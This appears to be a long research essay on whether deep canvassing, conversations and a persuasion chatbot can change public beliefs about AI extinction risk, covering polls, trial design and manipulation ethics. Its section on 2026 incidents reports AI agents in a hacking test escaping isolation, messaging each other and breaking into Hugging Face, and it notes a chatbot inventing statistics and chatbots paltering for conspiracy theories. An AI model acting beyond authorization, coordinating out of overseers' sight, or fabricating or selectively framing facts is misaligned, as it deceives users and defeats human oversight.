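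This is probably the best reading of the evidence, but the two studies are less comparable than they look. Most of the Harvard newcomers probably arrived quite worried rather than skeptical, since Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between how much people had known and how high their estimates were before the event. The self-described experts started from similar estimates, so they were informed but not skeptical. Neither study included many people who know little about the subject and think it is science fiction, and a canvasser would presumably meet a lot of them.

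The questions also differed in ways that affect whose views appear to change. All eleven skeptics in the 2023 project began at 3 percent or less, within the lowest range on the Harvard survey. A skeptic could have gone from 0.1 to 4 percent, a fortyfold increase, and still given the same answer on that survey. Three of the project's concerned participants lowered their estimates because they expected more regulation. Harvard respondents had to assume little interference with the companies, so these participants might have had no reason to change their answer to the Harvard question.

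The pattern within the Harvard audience has another possible explanation. The researchers asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People who had just learned something surprising might decide that they had known only a little, while those who heard nothing new might say that they had already known a great deal. This would link familiarity to movement even if prior knowledge made no difference. Asking before the event would have avoided the problem.

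The result for experts is especially uncertain. Even if experts were as likely to move up as the people who knew a great deal, there would be about a one in twelve chance that nobody in a group of ten moved up. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate Kestin's objections, but acknowledge that two people moving down is weak evidence of a trend.

If newcomers' views do shift more easily, that may be because they are forming an opinion for the first time, as Broockman suggested of voters in Miami, and not because the argument is good. In that case, an hour with a good speaker who thinks the danger is exaggerated might shift their views just as far the other way. A trial could measure how much of the first change lasts by randomly assigning newcomers to a speaker from either side and then letting everyone hear the opposing one.

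Wilson also ran a small study of newcomers, using texts instead of conversations. He randomly assigned 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, to read one of four short explanations of AI risk. Afterward, 79 percent said the reading had made them more concerned, and 21 percent said much more. He had no comparison group that read about something else. He also did not ask participants about their views beforehand, so they had to judge for themselves how much they had changed, right after reading a text whose purpose was obvious.

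He describes the effect on concern as moderate, citing a Cohen's f of 0.228. Cohen's f measures how far the averages of several groups differ from each other, relative to the spread within the groups. Here it compares the four texts with each other, so it doesn't measure the effect of reading them. If all four had doubled everyone's concern, f would have been zero. The differences between the texts were not statistically significant (p = 0.179), although a story about people gradually losing control raised concern more than an abstract explanation of how AI pursues goals. Given the earlier evidence on stories, that comparison is worth testing in a larger trial.

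In an earlier series of interviews in 2022, Vael Gates spoke individually with AI researchers and presented them with the main arguments for AI risk. The interviews are a useful record of how specialists responded, but without a comparison group they could not show how much the conversations changed anyone's mind.

### On the street in New York

Unlike people who go to a lecture on extinction, people who meet a canvasser haven't chosen to hear about it. In the spring of 2026, a volunteer raised the subject with voters while campaigning for Alex Bores in the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. The volunteer had done about 160 hours of persuasion canvassing for various campaigns since 2020, including only about five shifts for Bores.

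The volunteer reported that about nine in ten of the voters who stopped had the full conversation about AI, and that it had never been so easy to interest people in an issue. The volunteer counted four to eight conversations an hour as persuasive, meaning that the voter took a leaflet or left a name and zip code, and that the volunteer believed the voter had become at least 15 percent more likely to vote for Bores.

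If that means 15 percentage points, the conversations gained Bores roughly 0.6 to 1.2 votes an hour. In the 2018 immigration trial, canvassers needed more than eight hours of conversation to gain one supporter of a policy, or about 0.12 an hour. The volunteer's estimate is five to ten times higher. A larger effect is possible in a primary, where voters can't simply follow their party and may know little about the candidates. But the estimate has the same weakness as any canvasser's impression of how well a conversation went, because nobody surveyed these voters later and people may take a leaflet just to be polite.

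Other people concerned about AI disputed what the voters had been agreeing to. One argued that when people worry about losing control of AI, they mean that employers, companies and governments will use it in ways that ordinary people can't influence. On this view, the idea of AI itself taking over is so strange that most voters would think of it only when talking about films. The volunteer replied that phrases such as "could lose control over" went well beyond everyday complaints, and that voters also responded to the point that AI companies do not understand how their own systems work. But the volunteer did not ask people to agree that AI might kill everyone, or to rank extinction above unemployment. The volunteer also did not know of anyone else in the group who used the language of existential risk with voters.

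Opinion polls offer some evidence for both sides. Wilson cites a YouGov poll in which 17 percent of people thought it very likely that AI would lead to human extinction and another 27 percent thought it somewhat likely, so some voters would already have been familiar with the idea. Yet in a 2023 survey by the research organization Rethink Priorities, 72 percent of American adults worried little or not at all about AI risks. Many people evidently tell pollsters that extinction is possible but otherwise give it little thought. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centers long before extinction entered the mainstream conversation. This makes it more likely that many of the New York voters had everyday harms in mind.

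It hardly mattered to the campaign whether voters were worried about jobs or extinction, because their votes counted the same. But the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether conversations can change beliefs about catastrophe. The simplest way to find out which worry voters had in mind would have been to ask them what they thought losing control would look like and record their answers. A deep canvass begins with the same kind of open question. The answers might be different now that politicians and the press discuss extinction openly, as Axios describes.

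### A chatbot that argues for extinction risk

The AI Safety and Governance Fund, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI, has tried to automate conversations about this risk. Samin (2025), in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* ("x-risk-pilling" is slang for convincing people that the risk is real), describes a chatbot that invites people to say why they doubt that AI will kill everyone and then answers them. It imitates how Samin talks to people, including Uber drivers and the staff of members of parliament. He pays attention to their questions, works out what information they are missing and supplies it.

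Samin listens to decide what to say next, and Santoro and colleagues did not test this use of listening. His method is closer to the one in Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy beliefs, where a chatbot responded to each person's own reasons. This similarity doesn't show that his method works as well, because the evidence for theirs comes from experiments that had control groups and measured belief before and after.

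Samin's chatbot asks people how helpful a reply was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". When he announced the project in October 2025, 24 people had answered, giving a median rating of 5 and an average of 4.46. The AI Safety and Governance Fund shows the same scores, out of 10, on its website under the words "This approach works".

The scores don't establish that. The question and its answer combine helpfulness with changing one's mind, but a person could find a reply very helpful without believing its conclusion. A 5 could mean that someone is now half convinced or that the explanation was mediocre. Low scores are just as ambiguous, because at least one person who answered zero was already convinced before the conversation. Some AI safety researchers also gave high scores, which Samin himself found suspicious because they presumably had no doubts to overcome.

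Samin was more worried about who had answered. People who rate a chatbot may differ from those who read one reply and leave, and he did not say how many left this way. The average rating fell after he announced the project on a forum whose readers mostly knew the arguments, and it was higher among people who came through advertisements. This fits the idea that newcomers change their views more, but with so few ratings it could also be chance. Only about 5 percent of the people who saw the advertisements clicked on them, so even these users had shown more interest than most.

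The chatbot also cited a statistic and a quotation that did not exist, and the reader who found this called it dishonest. Samin acknowledged that it invents links and sometimes figures, but said this was rare because most conversations are about arguments rather than surveys. Such inventions complicate measurement because a person persuaded by an invented figure would give the same high score as one persuaded by a sound argument.

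A proper test would not be hard to set up. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers randomly assigned some people to discuss a neutral topic with an AI, as a comparison group for political persuasion. Samin could randomly assign a comparison group in the same way and ask everyone, before the conversation and a month later, to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next century. A reader of his announcement suggested a question of this kind. The question does not mention AI, so it gives people less of a hint about the answer the researchers want.

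## Which parts of the method fit beliefs about AI catastrophe

Without a trial of deep canvassing on AI risk, the best way to judge whether the method fits is to check whether the subject has the features it relies on. AI risk lacks one of the most important ones, people who have experienced the harm and can describe it. In other respects, it may suit the method better than immigration or abortion, because fewer people have made up their minds about it.

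### Stories about something that has not happened

The best-supported part of a deep canvass is hearing about the experience of someone in the affected group. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no survivors to describe one, and a catastrophe that caused extinction would leave none.

Kalla and Broockman borrow a definition of narrative as "causally and chronologically related events played out by sentient characters". A forecast about AI has causal steps, but its events have not happened and it often has no characters. A canvasser could invent a character, but listeners can probably dismiss an imagined future more easily than something that happened to the canvasser's friend.

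Real people's stories can supply part of what is missing. For example, a canvasser could talk about an engineer who left an AI company because of what she saw there, since storytellers in the earlier research could tell other people's stories. But the engineer's story would be about worry, whereas the teacher's students in the immigration video had already been unable to afford college.

A parallel in the listener's own life is easier to find. A canvasser could ask about a time when a bank's computer made a decision about the person that nobody at the bank could explain or reverse. Many people have a memory like that, and it makes the idea of an uncontrollable AI vivid. But while remembering someone's compassion gives people a reason to help others, remembering a fight with a bank's software gives them no evidence about whether an AI could defeat every human attempt to stop it. Kalla and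 Broockman found that analogic perspective-taking was not necessary for the method to work, so a canvasser may lose little by leaving it out.

### Pride, party and unsettled opinions

Kalla and Broockman theorize that people resist argument partly because agreeing would damage their self-image. A voter who changes sides on immigration, for example, may have to admit to having been unkind. Few people's self-image depends that much on their opinion about AI. Even daily users do not seem committed to defending it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48 percent of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans.

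Some people do have something to lose by agreeing. They may work in the industry or have told everyone that the risk is hype. Others may fear looking gullible, because the claim that machines could kill everyone sounds like a film plot. A listener who doesn't laugh or lecture might make it easier for them to take the idea seriously, though no trial has tested this. Donald Trump has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, so some of his supporters may feel agreeing means siding against him.

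Opinions about AI are still changing. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had worsened after two years of improving, most sharply among young adults. In the Rutgers surveys, the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. Immigration was a much harder topic for canvassers. Kalla and Broockman note that in a 2016 national survey, Americans rated "illegal immigrants" lower than any other group they were asked about.

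Views on AI also used to be unusually nonpartisan. In July 2023, three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the human race's existence, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). By the fall of 2026, the parties had moved apart. The Pulse of NH reported an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll on the risk of extinction. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) covered a Politico poll on the destruction of humanity and a pause in AI development, and Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) measured how much AI mattered to people's votes.

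| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could eventually threaten human existence (2023) | About 75% | About 75% | None |
| High risk of human extinction (2026) | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (2026) | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| AI development should pause (2026) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| AI is very important to my vote (2026) | 54% | 34% | 20 |

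Some pollsters defined the two sides by party, and others by how people had voted or planned to vote. Part of the apparent change since 2023 also comes from the wording, because people can easily agree that something "could eventually" be a threat. In the Politico poll, 17 percent on each side said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

These gaps are small compared with the one on climate. In the Pew survey, 66 percent of Democratic voters and 15 percent of Republican voters called environment and climate policy very important. But the parties' views on AI may still be shifting. In late 2024, Democrats were more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest, by 56 to 45 percent, but in 2026 Democrats were the more worried party. If AI becomes an ordinary party dispute, agreeing with a canvasser will put more people at odds with their party than it does now.

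### Policies that most people already support

A deep canvass usually asks for a view on a policy, and there are many AI policies to ask about. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 percent of respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

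The AI Policy Institute (2026), a think tank that favors a cautious approach, asked likely voters to choose between two options at a time. They preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, and to an outright ban on more powerful AI by 66 to 21 percent. When the only alternative to a ban was no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban. Support for a ban depended on the alternative offered, so a canvasser needs to know what people think the alternatives are.

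Canvassers who argued for safety standards would mostly talk to people who already agreed. Suppose a conversation moved opinion by 0.12 standard deviations, as the immigration canvass did among people who entered a conversation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, support for safety standards would rise from 86 to about 88 or 89 percent. Support for a pause, which was 48 percent in the Politico poll, would rise to about 53 percent. More people remain to be persuaded about a pause, but a pause would also cost more and provoke more opposition.

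### Probability, worry and policy support

"Changing someone's mind about AI risk" can mean raising the probability they give to catastrophe, making them more worried, or winning their support for a policy. A conversation might achieve one of these without the others. A homeowner can think a fire is very unlikely, rarely worry about it, and still want the house inspected.

Poll results differ greatly depending on whether they measure concern about extinction or how likely people think it is. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But only 33 percent told ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos that there was a high risk of extinction. Many people must be concerned about extinction without considering it very likely, which is reasonable when the outcome is so bad.

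Of the three, the probability people assign to catastrophe is probably the hardest to change by deep canvassing, because it is a belief about a matter of fact. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, evidence did far more than rapport to change such beliefs. The informed skeptics who debated AI risk for eight weeks in 2023 hardly changed their estimates. Stories seem more likely to affect how much people worry, because a vivid example can bring a danger to mind without changing anyone's estimate of it. Support for a policy is closest to what the canvassing trials measured. It depends on values and trust as well as forecasts, so a person who doubts that AI will kill anyone may still want outsiders to check what companies are building.

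Kestin and Soares measured two of these targets at their Harvard event. They asked for a probability and also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Nearly everyone agreed beforehand, so the total could grow very little, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent. Whatever caused the change, a survey should record how strongly people agree, because a count of supporters would have missed most of it.

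### Persuasion or priority

Many people already say that AI could end humanity but give priority to other issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between May 29 and June 3. Twenty-seven percent said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction likely and left AI off their list.

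In these numbers, voters who expected extinction also seem hardly any more likely than others to list AI as a top issue. If 27 percent of voters expected extinction and 25 percent expected it without listing AI, about 2 percent did both, which is roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction. The other 4 percent of voters who listed AI come from the 73 percent who did not expect extinction, a rate of about 5 percent. Given the rounding, the two rates could be the same.

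One explanation is helplessness. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* when a reporter asked him about AI, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Another explanation is that people tick "likely" in a survey without having thought about it much, like the "fake 10s" that the Leadership Lab's trainers warned volunteers about. These two groups need different conversations, because someone like Theusch needs something useful to do, while a person who has never considered the question needs a reason to think about it.

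The Argument ran its poll before the incidents of July and the public warnings of September, and AI has gained importance since. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked it 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen more than any other over the previous year. By October it ranked 11th of 16 in the Pew survey, just ahead of climate, though the two lists differ too much to compare directly. Forty-four percent of voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84 percent for the economy. Voters in the November midterms most often chose the economy as their most important issue, followed by the state of democracy, according to CBS News (2026).

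Getting most of the public to prioritize AI risk, then, looks harder than persuading them it is real. The immigration canvass is somewhat encouraging, because it did more to turn lukewarm supporters of a policy into firm ones than to win new supporters. But its surveys measured agreement and prejudice, so they can't show whether anyone came to see immigration as a more important issue.

Voters seem to care about the parts of AI they can see. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of midterm voters, and that large majorities opposed having one in their community. A canvasser could open with a proposed data center, much as the Trail canvassers opened with pollution and waste. The result would probably be similar too, with more support for a local policy but no change in people's beliefs about catastrophe.

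### How well the method might transfer

The best argument for using deep canvassing on AI risk is that people mean different things by the term, and an open question is the quickest way to find out what someone means. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. A canvasser who began with autonomous AI would be opening with the lesser worry for about half of them.

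The word "control" is just as ambiguous, as the dispute over the New York canvass showed. About eight in ten adults told The Associated Press and NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure AI stays under human control. Some were surely thinking of a machine that resists being switched off. Others may have meant that companies should answer to voters, or that people shouldn't come to depend on AI for every decision. Sixty-two percent of Americans saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI.

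Views that are still forming should also be easier to change than long-held ones. If Broockman was right about Miami, a friendly conversation most affects people who have never really decided, and many Americans haven't decided about AI.

The case against applying deep canvassing to beliefs about AI catastrophe depends on why people disagree. Nonjudgmental listening is supposed to help by removing a threat that makes people defensive. A skeptic who has calmly concluded that the argument for catastrophe is weak isn't defensive, so ten minutes of respectful attention may be pleasant but will give them no new reason to answer differently.

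How well the method is likely to work depends on why a particular person is unconcerned. Among specialists and people who have followed the debate, the main reason seems to be honest disagreement about the premises, and good evidence will do more to change their minds than being listened to. Among most other people, the reason is more likely inattention. A conversation can get their attention for ten minutes, although a good article might too. Defensiveness, which deep canvassing was built to overcome, may be the least common reason, at least until AI becomes a more partisan subject.

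### The 2026 incidents as stories

Until recently, someone explaining how people might lose control of AI had to rely on thought experiments. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, which investigated the episode, reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The same summer, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organizations during misconfigured safety tests.

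These events have much of what a good story needs, because they happened to particular companies on particular dates and surprised the people in charge. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13, but according to OpenAI's incident report, OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. This delay helps answer the common objection that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, since they first have to know that the AI is theirs and that it is misbehaving.

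The incidents lack a person the listener can picture. "About 700 agents" is a statistic, and listeners may not think of software as having experiences. The story would probably work better if it followed an engineer at the hacked company who was trying to find out what was inside its systems. A canvasser who has never met such an engineer should tell the story as something they read.

A catastrophe would require much more than what happened in these incidents. The agents were taking a hacking test, so they were supposed to break into things, though not into the target they chose. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. Their human supervisors regained control, and nobody died. For a similar episode to end in catastrophe, the AI systems would also need to be able to survive a determined effort to shut them down and have some lasting reason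 to resist it. The incidents are good evidence that AI agents can do serious things nobody authorized, but much weaker evidence about whether AI systems will meet those two further conditions, which is where informed skeptics disagree.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how far such an incident should move someone:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the incident if catastrophe is coming / chance of the incident if it is not)

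Suppose a listener thinks the July attack was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. If they put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent before hearing about the attack, they should now put it at about 2 percent, and if they started at 20 percent, they should now be at about 33 percent. A skeptic could reply that careless testing would produce accidents like this in either world, so the attack is about equally likely in both and should barely change the estimate. The same true story can therefore reasonably alarm one person and have little effect on another.

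The public also seems to see the gap. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 73 percent thought there was a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, but only 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction. At least four in ten Americans therefore accept the danger that the July attack illustrates without seeing a high risk of extinction, and hearing about the attack will mostly confirm what they already think.

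### A sample conversation

The conversation below is invented and untested. Dana is talking to her uncle Ray, a retired electrician, who has just said at dinner that talk of AI ending the world is a sales pitch.

Dana asks, "When people talk about AI getting out of control, what do you picture?" Ray says that he pictures the Terminator and that AI companies love it because it makes their product sound powerful.

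She asks this first because she doesn't yet know which risk he has in mind. If Ray had said he was worried about his grandson's job, the rest of the conversation should have gone differently.

"They do make money by sounding powerful," she says. "I've wondered about that too. Is that the main reason you doubt it, or is there something else?" Ray says it's a computer, and if it acts up, you pull the plug.

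Dana agrees only with the part she believes. Her second question brings out a more specific objection, and listening to it helps her answer the one that matters to him.

"I used to think that," Dana says. "Then in July some AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of the test and broke into another company. OpenAI then took about a week to work out that its own agents had probably done it. I keep wondering what plug the people at the other company were supposed to pull."

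The story is true and short, and it is about Ray's objection. Dana ends with a question, as canvassers do after a story, so that Ray can draw the conclusion himself.

Ray thinks about it and says that somebody stopped them in the end, and nobody got hurt. "That's right," Dana says. "It made me less sure about the plug, but it doesn't prove that one could get away for good."

Ray's point is correct, and if she had dismissed it and gone on to describe what a more capable system might do, he would have had good reason to discount the rest of the story. She also claims only what the incident supports.

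Then she asks whether anybody had ever wanted to turn the power on in a building he was wiring before he thought it was safe. Ray tells her about a developer who was in a hurry to open a restaurant and tried to skip the inspection. Dana asks if he sees any connection. "Somebody ought to inspect these things," he says, "somebody who doesn't work for the company."

This is the parallel from the listener's own life. It works here because Dana uses it to talk about inspection, where Ray's experience is relevant. The restaurant isn't evidence about whether AI could cause human extinction, and she doesn't pretend it is.

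Finally, Dana asks Ray where that leaves him. He says he still doesn't think AI is going to kill everybody, but he'd want an inspector. Dana says she is more worried than he is and asks if she can send him an article about the July attack.

The conversation probably didn't change how likely Ray thinks an AI catastrophe is. It may not have changed his view of the policy either, since most Americans already favor independent safety standards and he might have given the same answer an hour earlier. If it achieved anything, it gave him a reason of his own to care about a rule he would have supported anyway. Dana can't tell from his answer whether it did. She would learn more by noticing whether he brings up the subject next month.

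### A trial of deep canvassing on AI risk

A trial could find out whether conversations like Dana's change anything, and which part is responsible. The researchers would randomly assign people to one of four conversations:

- **Placebo.** A short talk about an unrelated subject.
- **Listening alone.** The canvasser asks for the person's views on AI, listens carefully and makes no case.
- **Story.** The canvasser asks for the person's views, then tells the story of the July attack through someone who had to deal with it.
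- **Information.** The canvasser asks the same questions, then gives the same facts about the attack without a character or a plot.

The facts in the story and information conversations have to match, so that only the storytelling differs. Stories have the better record in canvassing, but there is also a case for information. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), people said they wanted somewhat more of the public debate about AI policy to concern science than values, by 57 to 42 percent, though what they want from a debate may not be what persuades them.

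The listening conversation is harder to match in length, because a canvasser who doesn't argue for a position will finish sooner. Kalla and Broockman had the same problem with their shorter immigration script, and pointed out that filling the time with other material would only have introduced another difference between the groups. Researchers running the AI risk study could record how long each conversation lasted and accept that the groups will differ.

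The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest effect worth detecting:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − ρ²) / d²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. As before, ρ² is the share that the baseline survey explains.

| Share explained by the baseline | People per group to detect d = 0.08 | To detect d = 0.04 |
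|---|---|---|
| None | 2,450 | 9,810 |
| Half | 1,230 | 4,910 |
| Three quarters | 610 | 2,450 |

Three quarters may be too high for a trial about AI. The baseline did even better than that in the Los Angeles abortion trial, but Americans have held their views on abortion for decades. Polls suggest that opinions about AI are unsettled, which makes it a promising subject for canvassers. If the polls are right, people's earlier answers will predict their later ones less well, and the trial will need more participants and cost more.

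Even with only 610 people per group, about 2,450 people across the four groups would have to complete the last survey. If people responded, came to the door and stayed in the study at the same rates as in the 2018 immigration trial, researchers would have to send about 386,000 letters, slightly more than Kalla and Broockman mailed for the People's Action trial. Canvassers would then spend nearly 600 hours in conversation if each of the three AI conversations lasted 11 minutes on average. A video trial with recruited participants would be much cheaper and would make sense as a first step, though it couldn't show how many people would stay to talk at the door.

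A trial of this size could show whether each conversation beat the placebo, but it would have difficulty showing whether stories beat information, because the difference between two conversations that both work is likely to be smaller than 0.08. Detecting a difference of 0.04 would require 2,450 people in each group, even with a good baseline. Comparing three conversations with the placebo also increases the risk of a false positive, and a standard correction for this raises the number of people needed in each group from 610 to about 820.

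Each survey should measure probability, worry and policy support with separate questions. A single index, like the one in the immigration trial, could hide the most interesting result, such as a conversation that raised support for safety standards without changing people's probability estimates. At least one policy question should cover a proposal that divides people, such as a pause, because 86 percent support leaves little room for an increase. The researchers could measure priority by asking people to rank AI against other issues. They should also ask people, before and after the conversation, what they think losing control of AI would look like.

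The probability question needs particular care because some people answer 50 percent when they mean that they have no idea, and because wide answer ranges like those in the Harvard survey hide small changes. Instead, the researchers could ask whether AI is more or less likely than nuclear war or a pandemic to cause human extinction this century.

The surveys should take place a week, a month and at least four months after the conversation, and cover AI among many other subjects. In one of them, half of the participants could read a short argument that the danger is exaggerated. People will certainly hear from the other side on AI, and the jail trial in Los Angeles suggests that an effect can weaken considerably once they do.

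With 610 people per group and a baseline that explained three quarters of the variation, the trial's margin of error would be just under 0.06 standard deviations. An estimate of zero would therefore rule out an effect as large as the one canvassers achieved on immigration.

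## Honesty, manipulation and the effect on the persuader

A successful trial of deep canvassing on AI risk would show that the conversations changed people's minds, but not that people had good reasons to change them. A moving story from a sympathetic listener might persuade people of a false conclusion as easily as a true one. Anyone who uses the method on this subject therefore has to answer the charge that it is manipulative.

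### Why the objection is stronger for a forecast

Supporters' own descriptions of the method give the charge of manipulation some basis. Nonjudgmental listening is supposed to lower people's defenses, which they sometimes need. George Goehl, who directed People's Action, said in The Nation's *George Goehl Talks Deep Canvassing During the Age of Covid* that in these conversations "some trust opens up". JD Supra's *Take Some Lessons from “Deep Canvassing”*, an advice article for trial lawyers, quotes him as saying that sharing narratives "is perceived as less manipulative". That perception doesn't show that the method is less manipulative, because successful manipulation doesn't feel like manipulation to the voter.

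This matters less when the goal is respect for a group of people. A voter who hears how a waiter demeaned a transgender man learns something directly relevant to how transgender people deserve to be treated, and doesn't need to estimate a probability. The difference is one of degree, because immigration policy also depends on disputed facts, such as the effect on wages.

A true and moving story can still leave open how likely an AI catastrophe is. A story about the July attack on Hugging Face is true whether the chance is 0.1 percent or 25 percent. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated could tell an equally true story about an AI system catching a woman's cancer early, and the same listener might become less worried. Informed people disagree widely about the risk, so some sincere storytellers must be leading their listeners away from the truth, and how well their stories work doesn't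 tell us which storytellers are doing so.

### Whether persuasion depends on being right

When Samin announced his chatbot, which argues that AI poses an extinction risk, Ian Turner asked whether its success depended on being right, or whether someone could automate persuasion about the dangers of vaccines in the same way. Samin answered that it did depend on being right, because most of the conversations were about the arguments and the chatbot's arguments were valid. But he conceded much of Turner's point by sharing the chatbot only with some allied organizations, because he worried that someone could alter the prompt to make it argue for anything.

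When Samin posted the same announcement on LessWrong, a reader offered a better defense, arguing that a chatbot can be honest even if someone could easily adapt its code to make a dishonest one. This is fair to the person who built it, but it doesn't help users, who see only a fluent answer and have to work out whether the chatbot is honest.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how well users can do this. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The table shows how far belief moved in the chatbot's direction on a 100-point scale.

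| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the chatbot was about as persuasive when it promoted a conspiracy theory as when it debunked one. In the first, participants rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger and the chatbot as more collaborative when it promoted the theory.

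The third experiment gives Samin some support, since a simple instruction to be accurate cut the effect of promoting a theory by about two thirds and left the effect of debunking almost unchanged. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the chatbot didn't argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64 percent of the standard version's effect. It could do this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which is known as paltering. A person could palter about the July attack by describing it accurately but not mentioning that the agents were taking a hacking test.

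In the first experiment, debunking the theory also changed belief by 40 points or more in 16 percent of participants, compared with 7 percent when promoting it. When a second chatbot then corrected the first one's false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much correction matters. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people followed the chatbot that was always right 67 percent of the time and the one that was always wrong 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the first 38 percent of the time and the second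 48 percent, so they had not learned to distrust the chatbot that was always wrong. Arguing for the truth was an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their answer. Few people are that confident about AI catastrophe, and nobody can show them the correct answer to a forecast about the coming decades.

Most of this evidence concerns chatbots, and people may be less able to mislead. Jones and colleagues found that participants followed human advisers 65 percent of the time and chatbots 83 percent. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also found that people with an incentive to persuade were less effective than a chatbot, whether they argued for right or wrong quiz answers. These experiments tested arguments rather than personal stories, but truth seems unlikely to have a larger advantage in stories, because they usually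 contain fewer claims that a listener could check.

Samin is right that a valid argument differs from a trick, because a listener with enough time and knowledge can examine it. But the number of people an argument persuades is not evidence that it is valid. Another LessWrong reader usefully suggested testing whether language models are better at convincing people that AI is no great risk. If a chatbot argued both sides equally well, its success would not be evidence about the danger.

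### Telling people the purpose

The simplest reply to the charge of manipulation is to say at the start what the conversation is for. Deep canvassers do this only in part. *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists* (Kalla and Broockman, 2022) covers three campaigns in which canvassers named the issue at once, but explained why they were canvassing and what they hoped the voter would come to support only after the two had traded stories. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Deep Canvassing Handout* (2024) tells canvassers to ask for consent to explore the other person's reasoning. Asking is courteous, but it doesn't establish that the person has agreed to be persuaded.

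Persuaders may lose little by being open about their aim, since telling people that a chatbot would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory made no detectable difference to its effect. Some persuaders refuse to fake curiosity even where it might help. A LessWrong reader found that Samin's website put visitors on guard, and suggested a tone closer to "I care about your opinion, please share". Someone from the project replied that this tone would be misleading, because the purpose was to give people information they were missing.

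A friend needs to be more explicit than a canvasser about the purpose of the conversation. A stranger with a clipboard is obviously there for a reason, but a friend who asks about AI over dinner may just be making conversation. Friends also tell each other things they wouldn't tell a stranger, and someone who describes a painful memory may feel used if they learn that the question came from a script. It is also harder to get out of a conversation with a dinner guest than to shut the door on a canvasser.

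So the friend should say early on, "I'm worried about this and I'd like to convince you. Do you want to talk about it?" If the other person says no, the friend should drop the subject. In the invented conversation between Dana and her uncle Ray, Dana waited until the end to tell him that she was more worried than he was. It would have been fairer to say so before her first question.

### Keeping stories tied to evidence

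Another reply is that stories can illustrate evidence without replacing it. Eboni Taggart, training manager at the Deep Canvass Institute, told Common Dreams that statistics matter, but "they don't matter right away." She may be right about what keeps people listening. But telling the story first creates a problem when the forecast is uncertain, because listeners who have already formed an opinion from the story may judge the statistics by whether they fit that opinion.

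Some canvassers leave out evidence altogether. *A Qualitative Examination of Dialogical Elements in Anti-Racist Deep Canvassing Conversations* analyzes 15 conversations about reparations that White canvassers in New York held with other White people. The organizers encouraged canvassers to tell personal stories and avoid facts. That approach would be hard to defend in a conversation about AI catastrophe, since the disagreement is largely about facts.

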